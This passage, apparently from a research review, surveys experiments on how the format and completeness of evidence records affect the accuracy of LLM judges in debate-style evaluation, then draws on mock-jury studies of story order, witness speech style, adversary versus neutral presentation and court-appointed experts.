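| CSV | 37.1 (13.9 to 74.3) | −22.2 (−56.0 to +1.6) |

Markdown changed some decisions without making them better or worse overall. JSON changed more decisions, and accuracy rose in three of the eight comparisons and fell in five. Accuracy could also stay similar when many decisions changed. On the medical exam questions, the Anthropic service scored 55.4% with Markdown and 57.2% with JSON, yet its decisions differed in 16.1% of cases. Only CSV shifted accuracy in a clear direction, lowering it in seven of the eight comparisons. It also made some decisions less consistent across runs. When deciding which patient to treat first, the OpenAI service made the same decision in all three runs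 on over 95% of cases with each of the other formats, but on only 14% with CSV.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the services to list the evidence for each decision. They sorted the items into categories, such as age or symptom, and counted a shift when two formats shared less than 30% of the categories cited for a case. They found a shift in 25% of cases. The decision stayed the same in more than a third of those cases, so someone checking only the decisions would have missed the shift.

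One credit record described a married man of 50 with one late payment and an account that had been inactive for five months. Given the record in Markdown, the Google service predicted with a stated confidence of 80% that he would default, citing the late payment and his account balance. Given the same record in JSON, it predicted with a stated confidence of 95% that he would not, citing evidence that included his age, sex and marital status. A model's list of evidence may not reflect what determined its answer, but shifts like this make it hard to assume that structure is neutral. Giving every fact its own labelled field may make an irrelevant fact look as important as a relevant one. In a record of checks, this could happen with the date of a search or the name of the debater who requested it.

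These results don't transfer directly to a table in a judge's prompt, because each service extracts and reorganises a file before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to this processing. For example, bad parsing of a CSV file could lose the link between a heading and its column, which wouldn't happen if someone pasted the finished table into the prompt.

### No layout wins everywhere

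Tests that gave newer models the same information in different text formats found smaller effects, and no format was consistently better. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had 11 models write database queries after looking up the database's structure in a set of files. McMillan ran the queries and compared their results with the correct ones, so a correct query didn't lose marks for its phrasing. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and a compact notation called TOON. The differences were not statistically significant.

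YAML was best for five models, Markdown for four and JSON for two. Five of the six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 1.6 and 5.4 points higher with their best format than with their worst. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 84% with YAML and 72% with Markdown. The open models had gaps of about 10 to 20 points, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 71% with Markdown but 51% with JSON. Each combination of model, format and delivery method had only about 100 runs, so chance could account for several points of these gaps.

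*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared Markdown with plain text in prompts containing 10 to 160 instructions. Using Markdown changed how many instructions the models followed by anywhere from a gain of 5.1 points to a loss of 4.8, and for most models it helped at some instruction counts and hurt at others. Only Qwen 35B did clearly better with one format, which was plain text.

There is no good reason to expect a judge to be more accurate because its evidence is in a table. For strong models, the choice between reasonable text layouts mostly seems to add variance, often no more than running the same prompt again would. Weaker models can gain or lose much more accuracy, but the best layout for one may be the worst for another, so a designer would have to test each judge. Layout effects are also large enough to mislead an experiment comparing records with conversations. If the experiment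 tried only one table layout on one weak judge, a difference of several points might reflect how that judge handles that layout.

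## Can a structured record replace the original material?

The layouts compared so far mostly rearranged the same text, but a record of checks usually contains less information than the original material. An ideal judge cannot become more accurate by losing information, as the data-processing inequality shows, but a real judge might benefit from having less to read. In experiments from 2026, judges were less accurate when a model's notes replaced the original, but lost little accuracy when they saw only the passages nearest to each claim. Showing the original alongside the record did not always prevent errors, because several judges relied on an incomplete record over the documents beside it.

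### Notes as the only evidence

Many evaluation systems require a judge to write down criteria and evidence before it chooses between two answers. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested what happens when the judge can see only those notes when it decides.

In standard judging, the model reads the question and both answers, writes an explanation, and picks A, B or a tie. Structured judging also uses one call, but instructs the model to identify criteria and exact evidence from both answers first. The evidence lock uses two calls. In the first, the model reads the question and both answers and lists strengths, errors and evidence, with an instruction not to say which answer is better. The second call receives only that list, without the question or the answers, and gives the verdict. In a stricter version, the pointwise lock, two calls each assess one answer without access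 to the other, and a third compares the assessments.

Singh drew 500 comparisons from each of three datasets in which people had preferred one answer to another. Two judges decided every comparison under all four protocols, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 24,000 verdicts. Some of the figures below on answer order are calculated from the published differences.

| Judge | Protocol | Agreed with people (%) | Changed verdict when the answers swapped places (%) |
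|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 75.3 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Structured | 76.0 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence lock | 71.7 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pointwise lock | 67.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5 | Standard | 75.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 | Structured | 75.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | Evidence lock | 70.0 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | Pointwise lock | 69.2 | 12.7 |

Writing the evidence down made almost no difference when the judge could still see the answers. Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock cut agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, and raised order inconsistency by 9.5 and 8.0 points. It also did 2.4 to 7.2 points worse than standard judging in all six combinations of judge and dataset.

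The notes seem to have left out details that mattered. When a model compared Claude's explanations with the reasons people had given, the explanations included the decisive criterion in 72.1% of cases under structured judging and 65.2% under the evidence lock. The call that writes the notes has to predict which details will decide the verdict. It is also told not to weigh one answer against the other. That instruction keeps the notes neutral but may be part of the reason they are less useful.

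The lock adds a call, freezes the notes, separates the two stages and removes the answers. Giving the second call both the notes and the answers would show whether the missing answers caused the loss, but Singh did not test that. The human labels also never include a tie, so a judge that called more ties because it had less information would agree with them less often, even if it never chose the wrong answer. Finally, the labels are preferences, whereas a debate judge usually has to work out what is true.

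These results don't contradict Maiorino's, in which a table of oracle answers did less harm than a conversation. The results can differ because Maiorino's table held the same queries and answers as the conversation, while Singh's notes held only what a model had selected from a longer text.

### How much of a source a judge needs

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho varied how much of a source the judge received and in what form. They used 166 answers that AI systems had written from retrieved passages. Annotators had marked errors in 133 and found none in the other 33. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the question, a list of requirements for the answer, and one of five versions of the source.

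| Version of the source | Marked errors found (%) | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7 | 3.36 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the text) | 90.8 | 3.73 |
| The source without those sentences | 87.0 | Almost three times as many as with the whole source |
| Whole source with numbered sentences, and a citation required for each complaint | 92.2 | 2.88 |
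| Evidence graph written out as text | 97.9 | 18.39 |

When the judge saw only the nearest sentences, 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall, the share of marked errors that it found, but it also kept 94% when it saw everything except those sentences. It complained so often that many complaints matched real errors whatever it had read. In a related test, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge passages that belonged to a different answer. Recall rose from 61% with no source to 76%, while false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. False complaints are the better measure here, and they support using the excerpt, since they rose only slightly when the judge had the nearest sentences alone and almost tripled when it had everything else.

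An extreme case shows how misleading recall can be. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent and showed a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged faultless runs just as often, because the text it read was identical in both cases. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

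In a debate, the excerpt would depend on whose claims it was meant to cover. In the example of the closed ferry, the sentences closest to one debater's claim about falling takings might not mention the condemned boiler, even though it appears on the same page. An excerpt that also covered the opponent's claim about the boiler would include it. Covering both debaters' claims should therefore make an excerpt less likely to omit relevant evidence, though nobody has tested this with debate judges.

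Numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint reduced false complaints by about 0.5 per error-free answer, or about 16 across all 33. This result comes from a single run with one judge. Numbering alone would change only the format, but requiring citations also changes the judge's task, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

The evidence graph is the closest of the five to a formal record of checks. A small model tests whether each sentence of the source supports or contradicts each claim in the answer, and software links the results into a network of claims, evidence and requirements. A program that looked for fixed patterns in this graph did about as well as the language model with the source. Across 390 answers, the program found 92.7% of the errors and made 5.6 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 91.5% and 7.5 for the language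 model. But when the language model read the same kind of graph as text, it made 5.5 times as many false complaints as it did with the whole source.

The small model's scores may help to explain this. Claims with a marked error had a median support score of 0.986, barely below the 0.995 for claims without one. The program's results therefore depended heavily on its rules for combining the scores, and the language model may not have applied similar rules.

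Kumar and colleagues also had the judge restate the source before deciding. On summaries of long documents, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. The judge did slightly worse still when it restated the marking instructions instead, so the drop may have come from the extra writing rather than from detail lost from the source.

All these effect sizes are rough. Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before each experiment, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the threshold they had set. All four predictions about these versions of the source failed. False complaints rose with the excerpt, though they were predicted to stay level or fall, and numbering cut them by 14% instead of the predicted 25%. A small language model classified whether each complaint matched a marked error, and no person checked the classifications.

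### A list of things to look for

A structured list can help when it turns a vague question into specific ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI tools that listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. These tools often leave out facts such as a patient's allergy. An LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note usually misses the omission, because a missing fact leaves no sentence in the note to object to.

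Fox and colleagues removed one fact from each note in a set and measured how often a judge scored the damaged note below the intact one, where guessing would score 0.5. On 131 omissions held back for the final test, the best ordinary judge scored between 0.531 and 0.649 over three runs. They then split the task so that one call listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a later call marked each fact as present in the note or absent. This version averaged 0.786. They estimate that about a third of the improvement came from having a list and the rest from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

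At the checking step, the list replaced the transcript, just as Singh's notes replaced the answers, but here the judge did better. One likely reason is that whoever writes such a list knows to include every important fact, whereas Singh's note-taker had to predict what would decide a preference. In a blind test, the extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written into invented consultations.

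The gain was also possible with the transcript in view. A single prompt that showed the model both texts and told it to list the facts and then check them flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission, compared with 24.6% for a version of the divided procedure. The single prompt also wrongly flagged more of the intact notes, 6.2% against 2.7%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, and neither could detect that a fact was missing from its proper place if it was still mentioned in passing elsewhere.

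### An incomplete record beside the source

Singh recommends using a structured record to assist the judge while keeping the source available. This is sensible, but a judge who has both can still rely on the wrong one.

In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find unsupported sentences in news summaries. With the article available, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it also had a second, accurate summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70%, close to the 80% it flagged with neither text. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were actually unsupported, fell from 0.739 to 0.579, losing 82% of the gain from providing the article. The human summary covered only part of the article, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from it as unsupported. On questions with a single correct answer, where a reference leaves out no acceptable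 alternative, adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied the same problem with a kind of record that lawyers and engineers use. Internet standards are published as numbered documents, and an official index lists which document replaced which. Each question asked which document specified some technology on a given date, and the judge had to say whether the answer cited one that was still in force. The judge always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, minus any sentences that revealed the replacement. In some cases, it also saw a line from the index.

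With the correct line, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the index, so 24 outdated documents appeared to be current. They presented this damaged record in four ways. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record headed as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
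|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record, and the same happened with a second random set of deletions. Although the wording "no replacement recorded" was true, the judges still missed far more than they did with the documents alone. They read a missing entry as evidence that nothing had happened, much as the judges in Maiorino's pilot could read a "no" that meant "not addressed" as a contradiction. The judges failed to report conflicts between the record and the documents partly because the reply format didn't let them. When it did, Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 citations, but each of the other three judges did so for at most three.

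With the warning, three of the judges caught most of what they had missed, but GPT-5.5 went back to wrongly flagging some correct answers. These answers were correct because a newer document had updated the one they cited but not replaced it. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such answers from the documents alone and none with the plain record, which was right about all of them. It flagged 10 when the record was headed as an unverified note and 8 with the warning. It seems to have stopped using the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

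A label such as "unverified" is information about how far to trust an entry, so these comparisons vary the content as well as the format. They matter for a neutral record because it will rarely be complete. Someone has to decide which of the debaters' claims to check, and a judge may assume that a problem missing from the record doesn't exist. Saying that the record has gaps should reduce that error, but it may also make the judge discount correct entries.

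### Taking the verdict away from the judge

Even a judge that lists the evidence well may not follow its own list. In an experiment from *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with the list in front of them. Two open models used as judges sometimes chose one side although the evidence was mixed. In 27 of 58 such cases for one model and 13 of 37 for the other, the judge's own list included evidence for the side it rejected, typically two items.

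One response is to let software derive the verdict from the record. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, did this with a procedure they call a tribunal. It works on one claim and a packet of about eight short passages:

1. Two calls to a model read the packet separately. The advocate looks for the strongest case that the evidence allows, and the challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Each proposes findings, which are quotations offered as proof that the claim is true or that it is false.
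2. A program searches for every quotation in the passage it cites and drops any that does not occur there word for word.
3. Another call, the auditor, reads the claim, the packet and the remaining quotations. It doesn't learn who proposed a quotation or which way the proposer thought it pointed. It decides whether the quotation shows the claim to be true, shows it to be false, or does neither.
4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no further rule blocks it.
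5. If every admitted finding points the same way, that is the verdict. If they conflict, the verdict is "conflicting evidence", and if there are none, the tribunal abstains.

Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposer's reading because of *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which reports that an earlier score in a judge's context pulls its verdict towards that score, even when the judge is told to ignore it. The auditor therefore gets something close to a neutral record, with no speaker or argument attached to the quotations, and can still read the passages. But every version of the tribunal hid this information, so their study can't show whether hiding it helped.

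The test used 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The right verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45. The packets mixed the fact-checkers' own notes on the evidence with notes on unrelated claims. An abstention counted as "not enough information".

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
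|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| 9B judge, majority of five readings | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of 9B models | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled by that tribunal whenever it reached a verdict | 195 | About 21,000 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| 27B judge, overruled by its best tribunal | 186 | About 20,300 |

Pavlíček and colleagues tried six assignments of models to the tribunal's roles, and the resulting tribunals, on their own, were right on 153 to 164 claims. The verdicts they reached were reasonably accurate. The all-9B tribunal's verdicts were correct 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the 9B judge when it took a position. But that tribunal abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had decided correctly. It also had almost no chance of being right on the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, because the auditor would have had to admit findings on both sides.

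Some abstentions came from rules that were too strict. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the single judges rejected the claim, but all six tribunals abstained. In the all-27B tribunal, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim did not specify a period.

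The auditor largely determined the outcome. Tribunals with the same auditor agreed on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models had proposed the findings. Tribunals with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on 72% to 75%. Pavlíček and colleagues compare the tribunal to a second judge that assesses each quotation separately, without being told which side the quotation is meant to help. Breaking the evidence into neutral entries didn't remove the judge's bias. The 27B model's bias against calling claims supported was equally strong when it judged alone and when it audited.

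The tribunal worked better when it could overrule the judge than when it was used alone, because the judge's verdict stood whenever the tribunal abstained. This made every judge more accurate, by 3 to 10 points. But the tribunal also reversed 4 to 5 of every 100 correct verdicts, about twice the limit Pavlíček and colleagues had set.

*ProofPatch* (2026) compared the same two uses of a record, giving it to the judge to read and letting it overrule the judge. The judge decides whether a mathematical statement written for the proof checker Lean means the same as the original in ordinary language. Adding evidence from the proof checker to the judge's prompt barely changed accuracy, which was 0.840 with the evidence and 0.845 without it. Letting the evidence overrule the judge changed seven of 1,487 verdicts, five for the better. It had little to correct because the judge had already flagged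 40 of the 47 statements that the checker found to be false or contradictory.

### What the same computation would buy

Building a record takes extra model calls, so a fair test has to compare it with other uses of those calls. In the tribunal study, the majority verdict from five readings of the same packet, each in a different order, was right on 196 claims. The judge and tribunal combined were right on 195 and used slightly more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the combination being 4 points worse to 3.3 points better, so either method could be slightly more accurate. Reordering the passages, without the tribunal, changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of claims.

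Singh's comparison is less favourable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evidence lock agreed with people less often than standard judging did and used more than three times as many tokens per judgement (4,183 versus 1,279). In the medical study, the divided procedure cost roughly ten times as much per note as the single prompt when each consultation had one note, or three times as much when several notes shared the cost of the list. An experiment that gives one group of debate judges a record should therefore give the other group the same budget, for instance to read the transcript several times.

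Unlike a vote, a tribunal produces a list of quotations that a person can inspect. Their value depends on whether they justify the verdict, but Pavlíček and colleagues scored only the verdicts. They also ran the claims with the relevant evidence removed, leaving only passages from unrelated claims in the packet. The 9B tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims, compared with 43 for the 9B judge. Of the tribunal's 38 verdicts, 28 matched the fact-checkers', so some passages may have been relevant by chance or the models may have already known the answer.

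Others had no basis. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included a note from another case about a statement that had appeared on a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted the note as evidence against the claim, and the program confirmed that the quoted words were in the packet. The auditor, reading the quotation without knowing who had proposed it, agreed that the claim had come from a prank website. The tribunal therefore returned "refuted" based on a quotation about a different statement.

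## What have jury and courtroom experiments found about presentation?

Courts have to decide whether two opposing sides or a neutral party should present evidence to the judge. Psychologists have compared these arrangements since the 1970s using mock jurors, who read, hear or watch a trial and give a verdict. Some of these experiments changed only the order of the evidence or only who presented it, which few experiments with AI judges have done.

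Jury and courtroom experiments seldom measure accuracy. As *Jury Decision Making* points out, it is usually impossible to know whether a jury reached the right verdict. An experiment can show that a presentation raises the conviction rate, or that jurors understand it better, without establishing which jurors judged better. The most useful experiments vary the strength of the evidence, for example how well a witness could see the robber, and test whether the verdicts change with it.

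### Jurors turn evidence into a story

Evidence reaches jurors in an awkward form. It comes one witness at a time, out of chronological order, and often with gaps where nobody saw what happened. According to the story model, a theory by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors cope by building a story. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe the steps:

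1. The juror arranges the evidence into a causal account of who did what and why, and fills the gaps from general knowledge.
2. The juror learns the possible verdicts, mostly from the judge's instructions.
3. The juror looks for the verdict that best fits the story. This can mean deciding whether "pinned against a wall" counts as "unable to escape", which self-defence may require.

Jurors therefore base their verdict on the story and not directly on the testimony. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) reports an experiment in which 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative summary, three organised their thinking around the legal requirements, and two did neither. None relied mainly on a list of arguments for and against, which is roughly the format of a debate transcript.

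Pennington and Hastie tested the model in 1988 with a real case in which one man, Johnson, had killed another, Caldwell. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) recounts the two experiments. Pennington and Hastie reduced the trial to 119 statements, some belonging to the prosecution's story of murder, some to the defence's story of self-defence, and some to both or neither. In the first experiment, participants read the statements, gave a verdict, and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story. They also falsely remembered more statements that followed from that story but had never appeared. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

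The second experiment presented each side's evidence either in story order (the sequence in which the events had supposedly happened) or in roughly the order in which the witnesses had testified. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of participants voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. Participants were most confident when the evidence came in story order.

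The 47-point difference reflects two changes at once, since one group had an easy prosecution story and a hard defence story and the other had the reverse. The difference doesn't measure accuracy, because the experiment had no correct verdict to score either group against.

This result should apply to written records better than most courtroom findings do, because it comes from lists of statements and doesn't depend on a witness's manner. A record that groups the first debater's results in sequence and scatters the second's could favour the first debater, even if every entry is neutral. Putting both debaters' results in one chronological list would avoid giving only one of them that advantage. Nobody has shown that AI judges build stories as jurors do, so a designer would have to test this.

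### Why a coherent story can win without better evidence

According to Hastie and Pennington, jurors are more confident in a story when it explains more of the credible evidence, when it is complete, consistent and plausible, and when no rival story is available. They conclude that jurors pay too little attention to the reliability of each source and to the strength of the inferences linking the evidence to the verdict.

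Completeness is especially misleading, because adding an event to a story can make it more satisfying but never more probable. In the ferry example, suppose the first debater's story has five parts: the bridge drew passengers away, the ferry's takings fell by half, the service ran at a loss, the council refused to pay for it, and the council closed it for that reason. If each part has an 80% chance of being true given the parts before it, the whole story has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being true. Leaving out the loss would make the story feel incomplete, but the remaining four parts would be at least as likely to all be true as the original five. A record that verified three of the five parts could make the whole story look established even if nobody had checked the last and most important part.

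*How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes a range of approaches among jurors. At one end, jurors pick out evidence to build a single story and don't acknowledge facts that conflict with it. At the other, they construct several stories and compare each with the evidence and with the other stories. The single-story jurors were very certain and tended to choose more extreme verdicts, so a judge's confidence may partly reflect how few alternatives it considered.

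In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that the ease of building a story affected both the verdicts and how much weight participants gave to information about credibility. Participants remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so forgetting doesn't explain the effect. Their reasoning fitted the story model when they gave one judgement at the end, but looked more like adding up the items one by one when they gave a judgement after each block of evidence. Requiring a judge to mark each entry in a record may therefore change how the judge combines the evidence.

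An early summary can also give jurors the story they use to interpret the evidence. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% after one that introduced the defence's. The reported test statistic matches 15 convictions out of 20 and 8 out of 20, so the effect is large but the sample is small. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, the advantage comes from coherence, as listeners who adopt a framework then accept the facts that fit it and minimise or explain away the others. A short summary at the top of a record could have the same effect if it favours one answer.

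Hastie's claim that a weak defence story is worse than no story has less support. In results from his own laboratory, conviction rates were 48% to 54% with a weak story and 42% to 45% without one, and the difference could be due to chance.

Experiments also disagree about whether jurors give more weight to what they hear first or last. Early experiments by the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found an advantage for whichever side spoke last. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that such experiments had not followed the structure of a real trial. (This is not the Pennington who co-authored the story model.) With that structure, the evidence that came first had the advantage. A designer therefore can't assume that either position always has the advantage, but showing a given record to different judges in different orders would reveal whether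 order matters for that record.

### How a witness talks

Conley, O'Barr and Lind studied how witnesses speak in court. For *The Power of Language*, they recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974. Some witnesses spoke in what the researchers called a "powerless" style, with many hedges ("sort of"), hesitations, polite forms, intensifiers ("very", "definitely") and statements that rose at the end like questions. Poor and uneducated witnesses used this style most, while well-educated professionals and expert witnesses tended to speak in a more direct, "powerful" style.

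Actors then recorded the same testimony in both styles. When asked how long she had waited for an ambulance, the witness answered either "Twenty minutes" or "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes". The woman's powerless version contained 22 hedges and 73 hesitations, compared with 2 and 13 in the powerful version. Each of 96 undergraduates heard one recording and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

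| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerful style did better on every measure, although the difference in how convincing the woman seemed just missed statistical significance. These measures capture impressions of a witness rather than verdicts, and a more favourable impression is not necessarily more accurate.

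Conley and colleagues say that both versions gave the same factual information. By Simon's definition, however, some of the differences are in content. Unlike "uh", which adds nothing to an answer, "it seems like it was about" shows that the witness isn't sure. A record that reduces the hedged answer to "Wait: 20 minutes" removes the hesitations that unfairly damaged the witness, but it also removes the warning that the figure is an estimate. A separate field for uncertainty could keep that warning, for instance "about 20 minutes, from memory".

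The same researchers also compared narrative testimony, in which a witness gives long answers to a few questions, with fragmented testimony, in which the witness gives short answers to many. Trial manuals recommend the narrative style. *Social Attributions and Conversation Style in Trial Testimony* (Lind, Conley and colleagues, 1978) tested this advice on 82 undergraduates and 43 law students, who heard a re-enactment with either a male or a female witness.

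Narrative testimony clearly improved ratings of competence in only two of the four combinations of listener group and witness. Undergraduates rated the man 1.58 when he spoke in narrative and −0.29 when he spoke in fragments. Law students rated the woman 2.40 for narrative and 0.18 for fragments. The style made little difference when undergraduates heard the woman or law students heard the man.

The listeners' explanation for the style seems to have mattered more than the style itself. When a lawyer let a witness speak at length, listeners took it as a sign that the lawyer trusted the witness, and they judged the witness accordingly. The effect therefore depends on watching two people interact and guessing at their reasons. A record with no questioner lacks this cue, but if a transcript shows a debater answering a string of short questions, a judge may infer that the debater is unreliable.

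### Two advocates or one neutral presenter

Legal systems differ in who brings out the evidence, and Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* contrasts two models. In the adversary model, each side calls and questions its own witnesses and cross-examines the other side's, while the person deciding the case mostly listens. In the non-adversary or inquisitorial model, the judge asks each witness for an account and does most of the questioning, and the parties fill in what is missing. The inquisitorial judge needs a file on the case beforehand, because someone who knows nothing about it can't ask useful questions. A weak judge with one or two queries to an oracle has a similar problem, and in Maiorino's experiments it had only the debate to guide its questions.

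*Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel's review of a book by Thibaut and Walker, describes an experiment that Thibaut, Walker and Lind published in 1972 on whether adversary presentation protects a decision-maker from prior bias. Half the participants first heard a series of cases in which the kind of act in question had usually been unlawful. All participants then received 50 short factual statements about a new case, 25 suggesting that the act was lawful and 25 that it was unlawful. Some received all 50 from one neutral presenter, while others received the statements suggesting lawfulness from a defence presenter and the rest from a prosecution presenter.

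The earlier cases produced more guilty verdicts overall, and their effect was larger with the neutral presenter. Because the statements were the same, the comparison nearly isolates the effect of who was said to be speaking, and the neutral version did worse. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect advocates to be biased and discount what they say, but assume a single presenter is balanced and become less critical.

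The experiment shows that people do not automatically judge evidence on its own merits when a neutral speaker presents it. It does not show that the adversary version led to more accurate verdicts. If similar acts really are usually unlawful, the earlier cases should affect the starting odds, and resisting their influence would be a mistake. In a debate, a prior belief may also come from real knowledge of the subject.

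Advocates also decide which facts the judge receives. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment in which 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a stabbing. The students bought facts with points and then chose which ones to pass on. Half were told to serve a client and would earn more if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

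When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, the students with a client bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for those serving the court. When half or more of the facts were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. This supports a traditional argument for the adversary system, that someone who is losing will look harder. A neutral investigator has less reason to keep looking once the evidence seems to point one way.

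The extra effort came with more distortion. Lind, Thibaut and Walker scored each student's selection of facts from 0, for the same mix the student had found, to 1, for the most distorted mix possible. Students serving the court averaged about 0.04, and those with a client about 0.90. Some of this distortion may be sincere, since *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role shifts how people interpret the evidence.

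When opposing lawyers each select evidence that favours their own side, their biases don't necessarily cancel out. The client-serving students who faced another client-serving lawyer bought an average of 27.5 facts when a quarter of the facts favoured their side, and 17 when three-quarters did. If both sides passed on only the facts that helped them, the judge would receive about 7 facts for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger. Because the weaker side searched harder, it would have about 35% of the facts the judge saw, compared with 25% of the underlying evidence, and its case would look somewhat stronger than it was.

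A record could combine the strengths of both arrangements if the debaters chose what to check and software reported every result, including those that hurt the debater who asked. Debaters would still have a motive to search for evidence that helps their side, but the experiment did not test this arrangement.

Diamond and Zeisel warn against using these experiments to rank real legal systems. The participants were students, and the inquisitorial version was sometimes a parody. European courts also have lawyers on both sides who suggest evidence and ask questions, so the real systems differ less than the experimental ones. Diamond and Zeisel add that the best arrangement may lie between the extremes. Thibaut and Walker found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred adversary presentation, but this preference is evidence about which procedure seems fair, not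 which is better for finding the truth.

### Does a neutral expert help jurors judge?

Courts sometimes appoint their own expert because they worry about experts paid by the parties. *The "Hired Gun" Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) found that jurors were also suspicious of experts who were highly paid and testified often. Experiments give mixed results on whether jurors learn more from a neutral expert.

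Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, gave mock jurors a civil case about a car accident injury. In some versions, each side had its own medical expert. In others, a court-appointed expert also testified and agreed with one of them. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favoured a corporate defendant. Cooper and Hall interpret this as jurors using a mental shortcut. But the court's expert also broke a tie between the other two, so jurors had more evidence as well as a more neutral source. The case also had no known correct answer, so it is unclear whether following the expert made jurors more accurate.

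*Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (Brekke, Enko and colleagues, 1991) separated the expert's role from the testimony more carefully. In the study, 686 registered voters watched a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. The expert discussed either rape trauma syndrome or a polygraph test, appeared for one side or as a neutral witness, and gave either one-sided or balanced testimony. Another group saw the trial without an expert.

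Jurors gave the neutral expert no more weight than the partisan one. The 540 jurors who deliberated in groups also responded less to what the neutral expert said, so neutral presentation seems to have reduced attention to the evidence instead of increasing it, as one might hope. This may not apply to an AI judge that decides alone, because partisan testimony may have given the jurors more to argue about in their discussions.

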